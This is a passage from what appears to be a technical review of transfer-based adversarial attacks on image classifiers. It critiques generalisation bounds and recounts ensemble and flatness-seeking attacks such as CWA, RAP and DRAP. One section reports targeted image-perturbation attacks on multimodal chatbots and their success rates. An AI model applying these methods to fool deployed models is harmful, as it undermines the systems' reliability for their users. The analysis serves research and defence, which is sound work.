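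Taking every average under $\Pi$ instead repairs the proof. The surrogates are independent under $\Pi$, so the swaps are valid and $\mathbb E_\Pi\Phi\le2\,\mathbb E_\Pi\mathcal R_N$. The averages in Esposito and Mondelli's inequality are already under $\Pi$, so their inequality connects both sides of this bound to the actual surrogates. The population risk doesn't change, since it involves one model at a time. The theorem then follows as stated. In the counterexample, the second term of the theorem's bound approaches $3.53\beta$, so the bound holds but is uninformative.

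As of February 2026, the latest revision of Yao and colleagues' preprint is from May 2025. That revision and the conference proceedings version both contain the faulty step, and neither record lists a correction.

### Is dependence always bad?

Yao and colleagues conclude from the Hellinger term that attackers should make their surrogates more diverse. In their conference slides (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), they pair "independent data" in learning theory with "diverse surrogate models" in an attack. But independence describes how an attacker draws the surrogates, and some dependent draws are better than independent ones.

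Suppose the attacker knows that the distribution contains only A and B, and takes one of each. The empirical risk then equals the population risk for every input, so the attacker finds the most transferable example. The possible pairs are (A, B) and (B, A), each with probability 1/2 under $J$ and 1/4 under $\Pi$. With $\alpha=2$, the Hellinger integral is 2, the same as for two identical surrogates. The penalty is therefore the same for the best possible pair as for the worst, and larger than for two independent draws, which are identical half the time.

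Yao and colleagues argue that surrogates cannot be assumed independent because classifiers trained for similar tasks tend to get the same easy images right and the same hard images wrong. This agreement does not by itself make them dependent. Two independent draws from a distribution of competent classifiers will usually agree on easy images, because almost every model in the distribution gets them right.

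Whether surrogates are independent also depends on which distribution the target comes from. Suppose several people train networks on the same public dataset with separate random seeds. If the target comes from another training run on that dataset, the surrogates are independent draws from the target's distribution. If the target's owner collected a new dataset, that distribution includes the choice of dataset, and the surrogates are dependent because they were all trained on the same one.

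For networks described by their weights, even weak dependence can produce a very large penalty. If two networks have a million weights each, and corresponding weights are jointly Gaussian with correlation 0.1, the order-2 integral for one pair of weights is $1/(1-0.1^2)$, or about 1.01. Multiplying over a million independent pairs and taking the logarithm gives a divergence of about 10,050, which makes the second term of the theorem about $300\beta$. If the surrogates are exact copies with continuous weights, the integral is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

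Yao and colleagues' broader version, which uses a distribution over whole models, can reduce the penalty because many settings of the weights produce the same classifier, and merging them never increases the divergence. Nobody has shown that the reduction makes the bound informative for real networks.

Their example of dependence, which leads to a more hopeful conclusion, contains a mistake. They suppose that $f(N)$ of the surrogates are "key" models and that the others are chosen at random from these. With $t$ possible settings of the weights, they bound the order-2 integral by $t^{f(N)}$, so the penalty would disappear if the number of key models grew slowly enough. With one key model, however, all the surrogates are copies, and the integral is $t^{N-1}$, as calculated above, whereas their bound is $t$. When there are few key models and very many possible settings, the copied surrogates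 cause the dependence, so having fewer key models makes the penalty larger.

Esposito and Mondelli acknowledge that their inequality becomes trivial for deviations below a threshold that depends on the Hellinger integral, and they believe this is an artefact of the analysis. For the sequence of surrogates in the middle row of the table, they cite an older inequality that does improve with $N$. It gives an upper bound of $2e^{-N/75}$ on the probability that the average loss on a fixed input deviates by at least $0.1\beta$. For 1,000 surrogates, this bound is about 0.000003. The new inequality is trivial at that deviation. It is stronger for sufficiently large deviations, but these may be impossible in a transfer attack because the loss is bounded.

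### The mutual-information version

Yao and colleagues also prove a bound that, unlike the complexity term, depends on the attack. It uses the mutual information $I(\theta^N;z)$, which measures how much one learns about the surrogates by looking at the adversarial example. It is zero if the example does not depend on the surrogates. In the notation above, their result is

$$\big|\mathbb E[L_P(z)-L_E(z)]\big|\le2\beta\,D_{TV}(J,\Pi)+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\gamma\,I(\theta^N;z)+D_\alpha(J\,\|\,\Pi)}{2N}}.$$

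The expectation is over the surrogates and the resulting adversarial example. $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $J$ and $\Pi$ assign to the same event.

Yao and colleagues interpret high mutual information as a sign of overfitting. An example that contains a lot of information about its surrogates has been fitted to their individual features, which the target may lack. The counterexample with copies fits this interpretation. An attacker with copies of A chooses $a$ and one with copies of B chooses $b$, so the example determines which model the attacker had. If both chose $c$, the example would contain no information about the attacker's model and would transfer better.

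The total variation term is unnecessary. It accounts for a difference, for a fixed input, between the expected average loss of the surrogates under $J$ and under $\Pi$. That difference is zero, because the expected average of single-model losses depends only on each model's marginal distribution, which is the same under $J$ and $\Pi$.

This version also gives a direct bound on the expected transferability error for a given clean image. Since $z^*$ does not depend on the surrogates, its expected empirical risk equals its population risk. The attacker's example has at least as high an empirical risk as $z^*$, so

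$$\mathbb E[TE(z,\epsilon)]\le\beta\sqrt{\frac{\gamma\,I(\theta^N;z)+D_\alpha(J\,\|\,\Pi)}{2N}}.$$

For the copies of A or B, the right-hand side approaches $0.59\beta$ as $N$ grows. The actual error is $0.4\beta$, so here the bound is informative, whereas the main theorem gives at least $3.53\beta$.

Real attacks probably reveal more than this. If the surrogates are independent, $\gamma$ can approach 1, and the bound is below $\beta$ only if the mutual information is less than $2N$ natural units. For four surrogates, this limit is 8 units, equivalent to a choice among about 3,000 equally likely examples. For 18 surrogates, it is 36 units, or about 52 bits. An ImageNet picture has more than 200,000 pixel values. If the surrogates determine which of just 100 of them go up and which go down, and all the patterns are equally likely, the example carries at least 100 bits of information about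 the surrogates.

High mutual information does not prove that an example will transfer badly, since the bound is only an upper limit. An attacker could take a highly transferable example and encode the surrogates' serial numbers in the last digits of a few pixel values. This would sharply increase the mutual information, but the example would still fool almost the same models. Low mutual information is also not enough for a successful attack. Random noise has no mutual information with the surrogates, so its expected empirical and population risks are equal, but it rarely fools a model.

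Yao and colleagues add that simpler surrogates should reduce the mutual information and so improve transfer. This is plausible but does not follow from the bound, which contains no measure of the surrogates' complexity. A set of simple linear classifiers can still lead to a different adversarial example for every setting of the weights.

### What loose bounds can support

If the surrogates are independent and the complexity shrinks as $N$ grows, the transferability error must approach zero. The attacker only needs to draw surrogates from the same distribution as the target, without knowing the target's weights. This is a real result about the analogy between training and attacking, even if it requires an impractical number of surrogates. The example with copies shows that the result can fail when the surrogates are not independent, so a larger ensemble is not necessarily better.

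The theorem cannot be used to rank two small ensembles. When both bounds exceed $\beta$, they permit every possible error, and the ensemble with the smaller bound may have the larger error. The theorem also doesn't show whether reducing the surrogates' complexity helps, so this has to be tested experimentally. Reducing their weight norms lowers the bound on $\mathcal R_N$, but it also changes the models and therefore the example that the attack finds. If the targets keep their original distribution, simpler surrogates may represent them less well.

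Loose bounds are common for neural networks, but an attacker is worse off than someone training a classifier. With a million independent training images, the deviation term for $\alpha=2$ would be only $0.013\beta$, so the complexity term would be the main obstacle. With four independent surrogates, the deviation term is $6.5\beta$, and a better measure of complexity cannot compensate for that. A useful guarantee for a small ensemble requires more information about how the surrogates resemble the target, or a prior belief about which perturbations transfer.

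## The effect of ensemble size and model complexity in experiments

Yao and colleagues' bound is too loose to guarantee anything, but they use it to predict that an attack will transfer better with more surrogates, and that simpler surrogates will help when the attack overfits. The experimental evidence supports the first prediction much better than the second, although most of the experiments change several things at once.

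### Ensembles of up to 64 surrogates

Most ensemble attacks use three or four surrogates. To find out what happens with many more, one group of researchers collected 64 pretrained image classifiers from 26 families of architectures. Their attacks were targeted, meaning that they tried to make a model see a chosen class, such as a cat, instead of just any wrong class. They found that the success rate follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of surrogates $N$:

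$$\text{success rate}\approx a+b\ln N.$$

Under this formula, every doubling of the ensemble adds the same amount, $b\ln 2$, to the predicted success rate, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps only as much as going from one to two. The fit is moderately good. Its mean squared error was between 0.0023 and 0.0040 across five target classes, so it typically missed the measured success rate by five or six percentage points.

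The line appeared only with certain attacks. The main one, SSA-CWA, goes through the surrogates one at a time, averaging each one's gradient over several altered copies of the image and taking a small step. After the last surrogate, it takes a further step in the direction of the total displacement. SVRE also produced a straight line. MI-FGSM also improved with more surrogates, but it performed worse and did not follow the line, which the researchers attribute to conflicts between the surrogates' gradients.

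Some of the gain from a larger ensemble may also come from a longer search. In each round, SSA-CWA moves the image once for every surrogate and then once more, so it makes 65 moves with 64 surrogates and five with four. SVRE also takes more trial steps as the ensemble grows, whereas MI-FGSM takes one step per round regardless of ensemble size.

### Why the logarithm must stop

A success rate cannot grow logarithmically without limit, because it cannot exceed 100%. If an attack succeeds 30% of the time with one surrogate and gains 10 percentage points with each doubling, the formula gives 100% at 128 surrogates and 110% at 256.

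For untargeted attacks, the researchers set $\epsilon$ to only 2/255, because at larger limits the success rate quickly reached 100% and levelled off, which hid the logarithmic trend. That trend therefore describes only the middle of the curve, which must flatten as the success rate nears 100%.

Many curves are close to a straight line in $\ln N$ over their middle range. Suppose the true success rate is $N/(N+8)$, which never reaches 100%. It is 20% for two surrogates, 33% for four, 50% for eight, 67% for 16 and 80% for 32. A straight line in $\ln N$ fits these five values to within 1.5 points, much closer than the fit in the actual experiments. But doubling to 64 surrogates adds only 9 points, and doubling again to 128 adds only 5. Data with errors of five or six points could not distinguish this curve from a logarithm between two and 32 surrogates, yet the two predict very different success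 rates for an attacker with 1,000.

### Faster than the worst case

The bounds discussed earlier shrink as $1/\sqrt N$. The researchers who tested 64 classifiers derive a faster rate for the loss, $1/N$, when the number of surrogates $N$ is large. They argue that the best input for the surrogates lies at a distance of about $1/\sqrt N$ from the best input for all models. Near a smooth optimum, the loss changes with the square of the distance, so using four times as many surrogates halves the distance and cuts the shortfall in loss to a quarter.

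The derivation assumes that the surrogates are independent and that the gradient is zero at the optimum. The gradient is usually not zero for an adversarial example at the edge of the perturbation limit, where moving further would increase the loss but is not allowed.

At the edge of the allowed range, the error can fall even faster. Suppose brightening a certain pixel raises the loss on 70% of models and lowers it by the same amount on the other 30%. The attacker moves the pixel as far as the limit allows, in the direction that raises the loss on most surrogates. The chance of choosing the wrong direction is 30% with one surrogate, 16% with five independent surrogates, 8% with eleven and under 2% with 25. At a rate of $1/\sqrt N$, it would still be 6% with 25. For large ensembles, the error in this example falls exponentially with $N$.

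The researchers also describe the loss and the success rate in their experiments as converging exponentially. The pixel example shows how that could happen, but exponential convergence is hard to reconcile with their logarithm. It means that each extra surrogate closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, whereas under a logarithm each doubling of the number of surrogates adds the same gain.

Rapid improvement does not contradict the worst-case bounds, which must hold for every distribution of models. If 51% of models favoured brightening the pixel instead of 70%, a vote of 25 surrogates would still be wrong about 46% of the time, though each mistake would matter less. For any number of surrogates $N$, some split is close enough to even that the expected error is still of order $1/\sqrt N$. Real image classifiers may agree much more than this about which direction to perturb an image. A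 bound that used a measure of their agreement could be tighter, but a measured curve doesn't provide such a bound for models outside the experiment.

### What comes with a larger ensemble

The researchers picked their 64 classifiers to be diverse, so a larger ensemble also contained more kinds of architecture. Yao and colleagues' 54-model experiment has the same problem, because its larger ensembles added convolutional networks to fully connected ones. Despite their different architectures, all but two of the 64 classifiers had only standard training on the same ImageNet photographs, so the experiment provides little evidence about independent surrogates.

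A larger ensemble is also more likely to include a model that resembles the target. Suppose one model in ten resembles the target closely enough for an attack on it to transfer. If the attacker draws surrogates at random, the chance of having at least one such model is 10% with one surrogate, 34% with four, 81% with 16 and 99.9% with 64. If one such surrogate is enough for the ensemble attack to succeed, the success rate would rise steeply with ensemble size even without any benefit from averaging over many models.

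At least in small ensembles, an attacker can get most of the benefit of an extra surrogate without computing its gradient at every step. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), an ordinary MI-FGSM attack on four surrogates averaged 45.2% across eight targets and defences and used 18.4 GB of memory, while a smaller version averaged 40.6% and used 13.3 GB. A selective attack, which uses only some of the surrogates at a time, matched the 45.2% average with 13.3 GB. Another variant averaged 44.4% with 11.2 GB.

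### Attacks on multimodal models

The study with the 64 classifiers also included attacks on chatbots that accept images. The surrogates were 12 versions of CLIP, a type of model that represents images and captions in a shared space. The success rate again rose linearly with $\ln N$, but only up to 12 surrogates were tested. The targets included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which have all since been replaced by newer models.

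An attack counted as successful if GPT-4 judged that the chatbot's description of the image mentioned the chosen object. At $\epsilon=16/255$, the average success rate over five objects was 86% for GPT-4o, 78% for Gemini and 73% for Claude. At 8/255, the averages were 47%, 32% and 38%, so Claude was the most resistant at the larger limit and Gemini at the smaller one. The choice of object mattered even more. At 16/255, the attack succeeded at least 88% of the time with a cat on every chatbot tested, but at most 55% of the time with a car.

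The perturbations looked more like the chosen object as the ensemble grew. At a much larger perturbation limit of 64/255, the images showed recognisable fur, tyres and antlers, so a chatbot that mentions a deer in such a picture is partly right rather than simply mistaken. This resemblance may also help explain why perturbations from large ensembles transfer well. If 64 classifiers all associate a feature with deer, other models and people are likely to do so too.

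### Capping the weights

Yao and colleagues' bound on the Rademacher complexity contains $T$, the product of the layers' weight norms. To test whether a smaller $T$ strengthens the attack, they capped the surrogates' weight norms and measured the targets' accuracy on the resulting adversarial examples, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Cap on weight norm | Average target accuracy after the attack |
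|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.05% |
| 1.0 | 77.85% |
| 5.0 | 80.45% |

Tightening the cap from 5.0 to 1.0 strengthened the attack by 2.6 points, as predicted, but tightening it to 0.1 weakened the attack by 14.2 points. The bound on the complexity cannot explain this reversal, because it keeps falling as the cap tightens. If the cap applied to each layer of a three-layer network, the largest possible $T$ would be 125 at a cap of 5.0, 1 at 1.0 and 0.001 at 0.1.

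Learning theory explains why intermediate model complexity can work best, since a model that is too simple underfits. Yao and colleagues allow for this by recommending simpler surrogates only when the attack overfits. An attacker following this advice has to check for overfitting on held-out models. If the attack already fails on its own surrogates, simplifying them is unlikely to help.

Besides limiting complexity, a tight cap may make a network less accurate, and it makes the output less sensitive to changes in the input. With three layers each capped at 0.1 and inputs of norm 30, no score could exceed 0.03, so the network would give every class almost the same probability. Attacks on such surrogates could transfer badly simply because the surrogates had learned little.

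Weight norms are also a poor measure of how simple a classifier is. In a three-layer network with no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input) and with ReLU hidden units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, dividing all the weights by ten divides the scores by 1,000 but leaves every predicted label the same. Any example that fooled the original network also fools the rescaled one, although $T$ is 1,000 times smaller. If all the networks were rescaled in this way, the bound would fall but the same examples would transfer.

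Yao and colleagues also suggest that simpler surrogates may be less diverse, but their 54-model experiment partly contradicts this. Stronger weight decay, which they treat as lower complexity, sometimes went with more variance late in an attack. They call this a trade-off between diversity and complexity, but if lower complexity brings more diversity, an attacker who wants simple and diverse surrogates does not have to choose between the two.

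### Fine-tuning with a sparse softmax

In their other test, on ImageNet, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the surrogates with a loss based on a sparse softmax, which can give unlikely classes a probability of exactly zero. An ordinary softmax gives every class a positive probability, so the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero and training can always lower it by pushing the scores further apart, often with larger weights. A sparse softmax can remove this pressure once the correct class's score is far enough above the others.

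The fine-tuned surrogates raised MI-FGSM's success rate only slightly, from 66.0% to 68.9% on ResNet-50 and from 37.3% to 39.0% on the transformer ViT-B16, and slightly lowered it on some other targets.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of complexity, because fine-tuning gives the surrogates more training and changes their confidence and gradients. Li, Guo and colleagues had obtained a much larger gain by fine-tuning a surrogate for a different purpose, to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. A fairer control would be the same surrogates fine-tuned for just as long with an ordinary softmax.

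### An experiment that would separate the causes

To separate the effects of ensemble size, dependence between surrogates and model complexity, a researcher could train many networks with a single architecture on random samples from a large collection of images. Each surrogate in an independent ensemble would have its own sample, while all the surrogates in a dependent ensemble would share one, with a new sample drawn for each ensemble. Each surrogate would then have the same distribution in both groups, so the groups would differ only in the dependence between surrogates. The targets would be other networks with the same architecture, each trained on its own sample.

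The researcher would then attack with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 surrogates. If only the number of surrogates matters, the success rate should rise equally in both groups. If dependence matters, the ensembles with shared data should level off earlier, because adding surrogates cannot correct for the peculiarities of one sample. The researcher would need to run each comparison once with an equal number of steps and once with an equal number of gradient computations, so that larger ensembles do not gain an advantage just from a longer search. Each comparison would also need dozens of targets, since the targets serve as test data.

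To test the effect of model complexity, the researcher could repeat the attacks using surrogates with different weight caps, keeping only those with similar accuracy on clean images and rescaling their outputs to similar confidence. Repeating the test with spectral regularisation and early stopping would show whether other ways of simplifying a surrogate have the same effect.

The researcher could also estimate the Rademacher complexity instead of relying on weight norms, by searching for the best input for each of many random sets of signs and averaging the results. The estimate will be too low if the search misses the best inputs. The results would support Yao and colleagues' prediction if lower complexity improved transfer mainly where the attack had succeeded on its surrogates but failed on held-out networks.

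### Choosing surrogates to stand for unknown attackers

Unlike an attacker, a company assessing how vulnerable its own model is knows the target, but it doesn't know which surrogates the attacker will use. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that testing every possible attack is infeasible and propose testing with a small set of surrogates, chosen based on how much they resemble the target.

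Cox and Bunzel measure the resemblance between two networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Both networks process the same inputs, and CKA compares which inputs produce similar internal signals in each, giving a score between 0 and 1. They recommend more than two surrogates, ideally five or more, with at least one scoring about 0.55 or higher and at least one scoring about 0.35 or lower, because they expect similar and dissimilar surrogates to expose different weaknesses. They would then estimate the risk with a regression on the results.

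They propose this method without testing it. They report that most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57, with a median of about 0.45. The two thresholds therefore select surrogates near the ends of the usual range and leave out the middle, where many attackers' surrogates would probably be. Averaging the results would not estimate a typical attacker's expected success unless the company weighted them by how likely attackers are to use each kind of surrogate. The regression could estimate success in the middle of the range, but the company cannot tell from surrogates at the two ends alone whether success rises steadily with similarity between them.

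Even if the company drew five surrogates at random from those that attackers use, their average success rate could be 55 points below the true average at 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. The company also needs to test ensemble attacks, since an attacker who combines dozens of surrogates may succeed even if each of the company's five fails on its own.

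## PAC-Bayes bounds and the flatness of the loss

Success against a few surrogates guarantees little about unseen models, so some researchers also study the shape of the loss around the adversarial example. Suppose a surrogate's loss has a narrow peak, where it reaches 10 but drops to 2 one unit away, and a broad plateau, where it stays at 8 for three units in every direction from the middle. An attacker who only maximises the loss picks the peak. If the target's loss is the same but shifted by one unit, the example from the peak has a loss of only 2 on the target, while one from the middle of the plateau still has a loss of 8.

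This argument assumes that the target's loss is roughly a shifted copy of the surrogate's. If the target has no plateau in that region, the width of the surrogate's plateau does not help the adversarial example transfer.

Attacks that search for flat regions of the loss worked before any theory explained why. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) introduced PGN, which penalises large gradients around the example. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) introduced another such attack. Both papers acknowledge that the link between flatness and transfer lacked a theoretical basis.

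### Flatness in input space and in weight space

The sharpness of an adversarial example $x'$ in input space is the most that a small further change $n$ to the image can lower the loss:

$$\ell(f(x'),y)-\min_{\|n\|\le\rho}\ell(f(x'+n),y).$$

Sharpness in weight space concerns a trained network instead. It is the most that a small change $v$ to the weights $\theta$ can raise the training loss:

$$\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\ell(f_{\theta+v}(x),y)-\ell(f_\theta(x),y).$$

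In the analogy with training, the input takes the place of the weights, so a flat adversarial example corresponds to a classifier at a flat minimum in weight space. Researchers disagree about whether flat minima make classifiers generalise better, as Fan, Li and colleagues point out in *Transferability Bound Theory* (2024). One objection is that rescaling a network's weights can make its minimum look sharp without changing any prediction. Pixels have a fixed scale, so this objection doesn't apply to images. But dividing a surrogate's logits by ten changes the steepness of its loss without changing any label, so flatness scores from different surrogates are hard to compare.

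An attacker can also fine-tune the surrogate to smooth its loss surface. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025) traces this approach to earlier evidence that rough surfaces harm transfer. The attacks below leave the surrogate's loss surface unchanged and search for a flat region of it.

### Reverse perturbations and common weaknesses

In 2022 Zeyu Qin and colleagues turned the plateau argument into an attack called reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP). It solves

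$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\ \min_{\|n\|\le\rho}\ \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\ell(f_j(x'+n),y).$$

At each step, RAP searches for the small change $n$ that most weakens the attack. It then computes the gradient at the weakened image $x'+n$ and uses it to update $x'$. A point on a narrow peak scores badly because a small $n$ moves it off the peak. RAP begins this inner search only after a number of ordinary steps, since $n$ has little to undo when the image does not yet fool the surrogates. Qin and colleagues supported the idea with an illustration and experiments but gave no theorem.

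The common-weakness attack (CWA), which Huanran Chen and colleagues published in 2024, looks for regions where the loss is flat and also where the surrogates' local optima nearly coincide. Both properties help keep the loss high on every surrogate. Suppose each surrogate's loss falls by $\frac12h(x'-p)^2$ as a one-dimensional input $x'$ moves away from that surrogate's best point $p$. If two surrogates have best points 2 units apart and $h=4$, then at the midpoint the loss on each is 2 below its maximum. Reducing $h$ to 1 cuts this drop to 0.5, and so does halving the distance between the best points while keeping $h=4$. Like SSA-CWA, the version used in the 64-classifier experiment, CWA steps through the surrogates one at a time, which favours directions on which their gradients agree.

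### A bound for targets from another distribution

A PAC-Bayes bound compares average loss on a sample with expected loss under the distribution the sample came from. Applied directly to an attack, it would cover targets from the same distribution as the surrogates, but it would not cover a vision transformer if the surrogates were ResNet-50s. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a term for the difference between the two distributions.

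They measure the attacker's failure, so their risk $R$ is low when an example fools the models, and a flat minimum of $R$ is a plateau of high loss in the usual sense. Let $R_S$ and $R_T$ be the expected risks over the surrogate and target distributions, and $\hat R_S$ the average over the $N$ surrogates in hand. Then

$$R_T(x')=\big[R_T(x')-R_S(x')\big]+R_S(x').$$

They bound the bracket with a discrepancy term and $R_S(x')$ with PAC-Bayes. For a risk between 0 and 1, the result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$

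$$R_T(x')\le\max_{\|n\|_2\le\rho}\hat R_S(x'+n)+\frac{1}{c_1}D+c_2r+\varepsilon_N.$$

The first term is the average risk at the worst point near the example, so it is low only if the example succeeds on the surrogates and lies in a flat region of the loss. $D$ measures the difference between surrogates and targets, $r$ is an upper bound on $R_S(x')$, and $\varepsilon_N$ is a penalty for having only $N$ surrogates. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the trade-off between $D$ and $r$.

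Flatness enters through the PAC-Bayes step. Such a bound needs a probability distribution over candidates instead of a single one, so Zheng and colleagues surround the adversarial example with a Gaussian cloud of slightly noisier images. The prior is a wider cloud around the clean image. The penalty grows with the divergence between the clouds, and apart from smaller terms it is

$$\varepsilon_N\approx\sqrt{\frac{\frac d2\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\|x'-x\|_2^2}{\rho^2}\right)+\ln\frac N\delta}{2(N-1)}},$$

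where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $\rho$ is roughly the radius of the cloud around the example. A wide plateau allows a large $\rho$ and so a smaller penalty.

The proof takes two further steps to get from the cloud to a single example. First, it assumes that adding Gaussian noise does not improve the attack on average, which is plausible near an optimum but unproved. Second, it replaces the average risk over the cloud with the risk at the cloud's worst point. This replacement only loosens the bound, so the theory would support an attack that averages over random noise at least as well as one that searches for the worst case.

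### The penalty for a real image

The printed theorem replaces $\|x'-x\|_2$ with the perturbation limit. That limit applies to each pixel value separately, so the Euclidean length of a perturbation can be up to $\sqrt d$ times the limit, which is a large factor for images.

In their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues use 299-by-299 colour images, a limit of 4/255 and 200 surrogates. Their inner search changes each pixel value by at most 0.5/255. With $\delta=0.05$ and $\rho$ equal to the length of the largest change the search can make, the printed formula gives a penalty of about 0.43. With the correct length, the penalty is about 37.5, which is far above the maximum possible risk of 1. Reducing the penalty below 1 would take roughly 280,000 surrogates.

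Increasing $\rho$ does not make the bound informative. If $\rho$ is smaller than the longest perturbation the limit allows, the penalty for 200 surrogates is at least 15. If $\rho$ is larger, the neighbourhood contains the clean image, which the surrogates label correctly, so the first term is close to 1.

The theorem also requires independent surrogates. The experiment's 200 surrogates are snapshots from five training runs, 40 from each, so they are much less independent than 200 separately trained networks.

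### The discrepancy term

In its simplest form, $D$ is the largest difference between $R_T$ and $R_S$ over all examples whose surrogate risk is at most $r$. Then $c_1=1$ and $c_2=0$, and the bound on the gap is true by definition.

Restricting the comparison to examples that work on the surrogates improves on a mismatch term that covers every input. If the risk is 0 or 1 for each model and $r=0.1$, only examples that fool at least 90% of surrogates count. Two groups of models can disagree widely about other inputs without affecting the bound.

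Zheng and colleagues also derive versions from other divergences and use them to argue for diverse surrogates. In the version based on the chi-squared divergence,

$$D=\sup_{x'}\frac{(R_T(x')-R_S(x'))^2}{\mathrm{Var}_S(x')},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_S$ is the variance of the attacker's loss across surrogates. More variance makes $D$ smaller, so they recommend surrogates that respond differently to the same example.

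The constants cancel this benefit, because the theorem requires $c_2\ge c_1\mathrm{Var}_S/(4R_S)$, so increasing the variance also requires a larger $c_2$. Suppose there is one candidate example, with a risk of 0.2 on surrogates and 0.5 on targets, and $r=0.2$. Raising the variance from 0.01 to 0.09 reduces $D$ from 9 to 1, but with the best choice of constants the bound on the gap is 0.3 in both cases, which equals the true gap. Increasing the variance among surrogates cannot reduce the gap unless it also brings the risk on surrogates closer to the risk on targets.

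The argument for using different kinds of surrogate model is stronger. Another version of the bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes large if a type of model is common among the targets but nearly absent among the surrogates. For example, an attacker with no transformers among the surrogates cannot tell how well an adversarial example will work on transformers.

### From the bound to an attack

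DRAP, the attack that Zheng and colleagues build on this theory, combines a method for choosing surrogates with a method for finding flat regions. The surrogates cover four groups: convolutional and transformer-like networks, each with standard or adversarial training. For the experiment on ImageNet images, they fine-tune five pretrained networks for 40 epochs each at a high, constant learning rate and save a snapshot after every epoch.

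DRAP then goes through the 200 snapshots one at a time. For each, it takes five small steps to find the change that best undoes the attack on that snapshot, computes the gradient at the changed image, and updates the adversarial example with momentum. It skips the search for this change in the first five rounds.

RAP uses one reverse perturbation for all surrogates, whereas DRAP finds a separate one for each. The theorem contains the average risk at a single shifted image, which matches RAP. Separate perturbations make the test harsher, because each is chosen to increase the risk on its own surrogate as much as possible. DRAP therefore optimises a looser bound than the one its theory provides.

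### How much of the gain comes from flatness

Zheng and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 31 networks from the same four groups as the surrogates. DRAP had the highest average success rate, at 46.2%. SIA, which transforms different regions of the image separately and has no flatness term, came second with 45.1%. DRAP's lead came from the adversarially trained targets. SIA did better against both groups with standard training, by 82.9% to 80.3% on convolutional networks and 49.2% to 42.6% on transformers.

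The other attacks used only the five pretrained networks, so this comparison mixes the effect of flatness with that of 195 extra surrogates. The ablations help separate the two effects.

| Attack | Surrogates | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RAP | 5 networks | 25.4% |
| CWA | 5 networks | 34.5% |
| DRAP without the flatness term | 200 snapshots | 43.6% |
| RAP's flatness search | 200 snapshots | 43.9% |
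| CWA's flatness search | 200 snapshots | 44.9% |
| DRAP | 200 snapshots | 46.2% |

Most of DRAP's advantage over RAP comes from the snapshots. Adding them to RAP's flatness search gains 18.5 of the 20.8 points that separate the two methods, although the versions may also differ in other details. The flatness term adds about 2.5 points. It helps most against standard transformers, where it raises success from 36.3% to 42.6%, and hardly at all against adversarially trained ones. When DRAP also uses input diversity or Admix, the flatness term adds only 1.1 points, perhaps because random transformations already steer the attack away from narrow peaks.

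Separate reverse perturbations also did better than a shared one, so the part of DRAP that departs from the theorem seems to help.

DRAP has a larger lead in targeted attacks, where it succeeded 43.5% of the time with a limit of 16/255, compared with 29.4% for SIA and 19.5% for CWA. The difference in surrogates affects this comparison too. On CIFAR-10, DRAP led SIA by only 63.2% to 62.0% in untargeted attacks, and it did much worse on transformers, with 80.6% against 94.2%.

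DRAP needs little memory during the attack because it loads one surrogate at a time. But the attacker must first fine-tune five networks and store 200 snapshots, and the comparison of gradient computations leaves out this preparation.

### The objection from curvature

Fan and colleagues reject the view that flatter examples necessarily transfer better. They write the loss on a target $g$ as the loss on the surrogate $f$ plus a difference:

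$$\ell(g(x+\delta),y)=\ell(f(x+\delta),y)+D(x+\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is now the perturbation and $D$ the change in loss from surrogate to target. For small perturbations they bound the average of $D(x+\delta)^2$ by the average, over natural images, of

$$D(x)^2+C\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla D(x)\|^2+(1+C)\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla\ell_f\|^2+2\|\delta\|^2\sum_i|\partial_i^2\ell_f|.$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the surrogate's loss at the perturbed image, and $C$ is at most 1. The terms containing $D(x)$ measure how much the models differ on clean images. The other two terms measure the slope and the curvature of the surrogate's loss.

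Fan and colleagues measure flatness by slope, so they conclude that a flat example may still have a poor bound because of its curvature. They illustrate this with $\sin(x^2)$, which has peaks of height 1 at $x\approx1.25$ and $x\approx2.80$. The slope is zero at both peaks, but the second has five times the curvature. Moving 0.1 to the right lowers the function by 0.03 from the first peak and by 0.16 from the second.

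This is a good objection to attacks that reduce the slope only at the example. It has less force against RAP and DRAP, which look for the lowest loss in a neighbourhood and would therefore prefer the first peak. The difference between the models is a more general problem. An example can have a small slope and small curvature on the surrogate while the target classifies the whole region correctly, so flatness does not guarantee transfer. The bound also cannot show that a particular sharp example will fail, because it gives only an upper limit on the change in loss.

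The theorem's assumptions are also strong. It assumes that $\|\delta\|^2$ is small, but a perturbation that moves every value of a 299-by-299 image by 16/255 has a squared length of about 1,056. It also assumes that the probability density of natural images is bounded and has a bounded gradient. Fan and colleagues infer the second condition from the first, but it doesn't follow, because a bounded density can have a jump. The remaining assumptions are that perturbed images are less probable than the originals, that the surrogate's loss on the example is at least as high as the target's, and that the surrogate is a ResNet-like network with ReLU units.

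Fan and colleagues conclude from the bound on $D$ that the squared loss on the target is at least $|\ell_f^2-K|$, where $K$ is the bound. This does not follow. If the loss is 5 on the surrogate and 3 on the target, then $D^2=4$. With $K=4$, their formula would require a squared target loss of at least 21, but the actual value is 9. The bound instead implies that the average target loss is at least the average surrogate loss minus $\sqrt K$.

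They also advise choosing a surrogate whose predictions on clean images match the target's, which they say makes similar architectures or training data less necessary. Standard and adversarially trained networks are a counterexample, because they agree on many clean images but attacks transfer poorly between them.

Their attack, TPA, maximises

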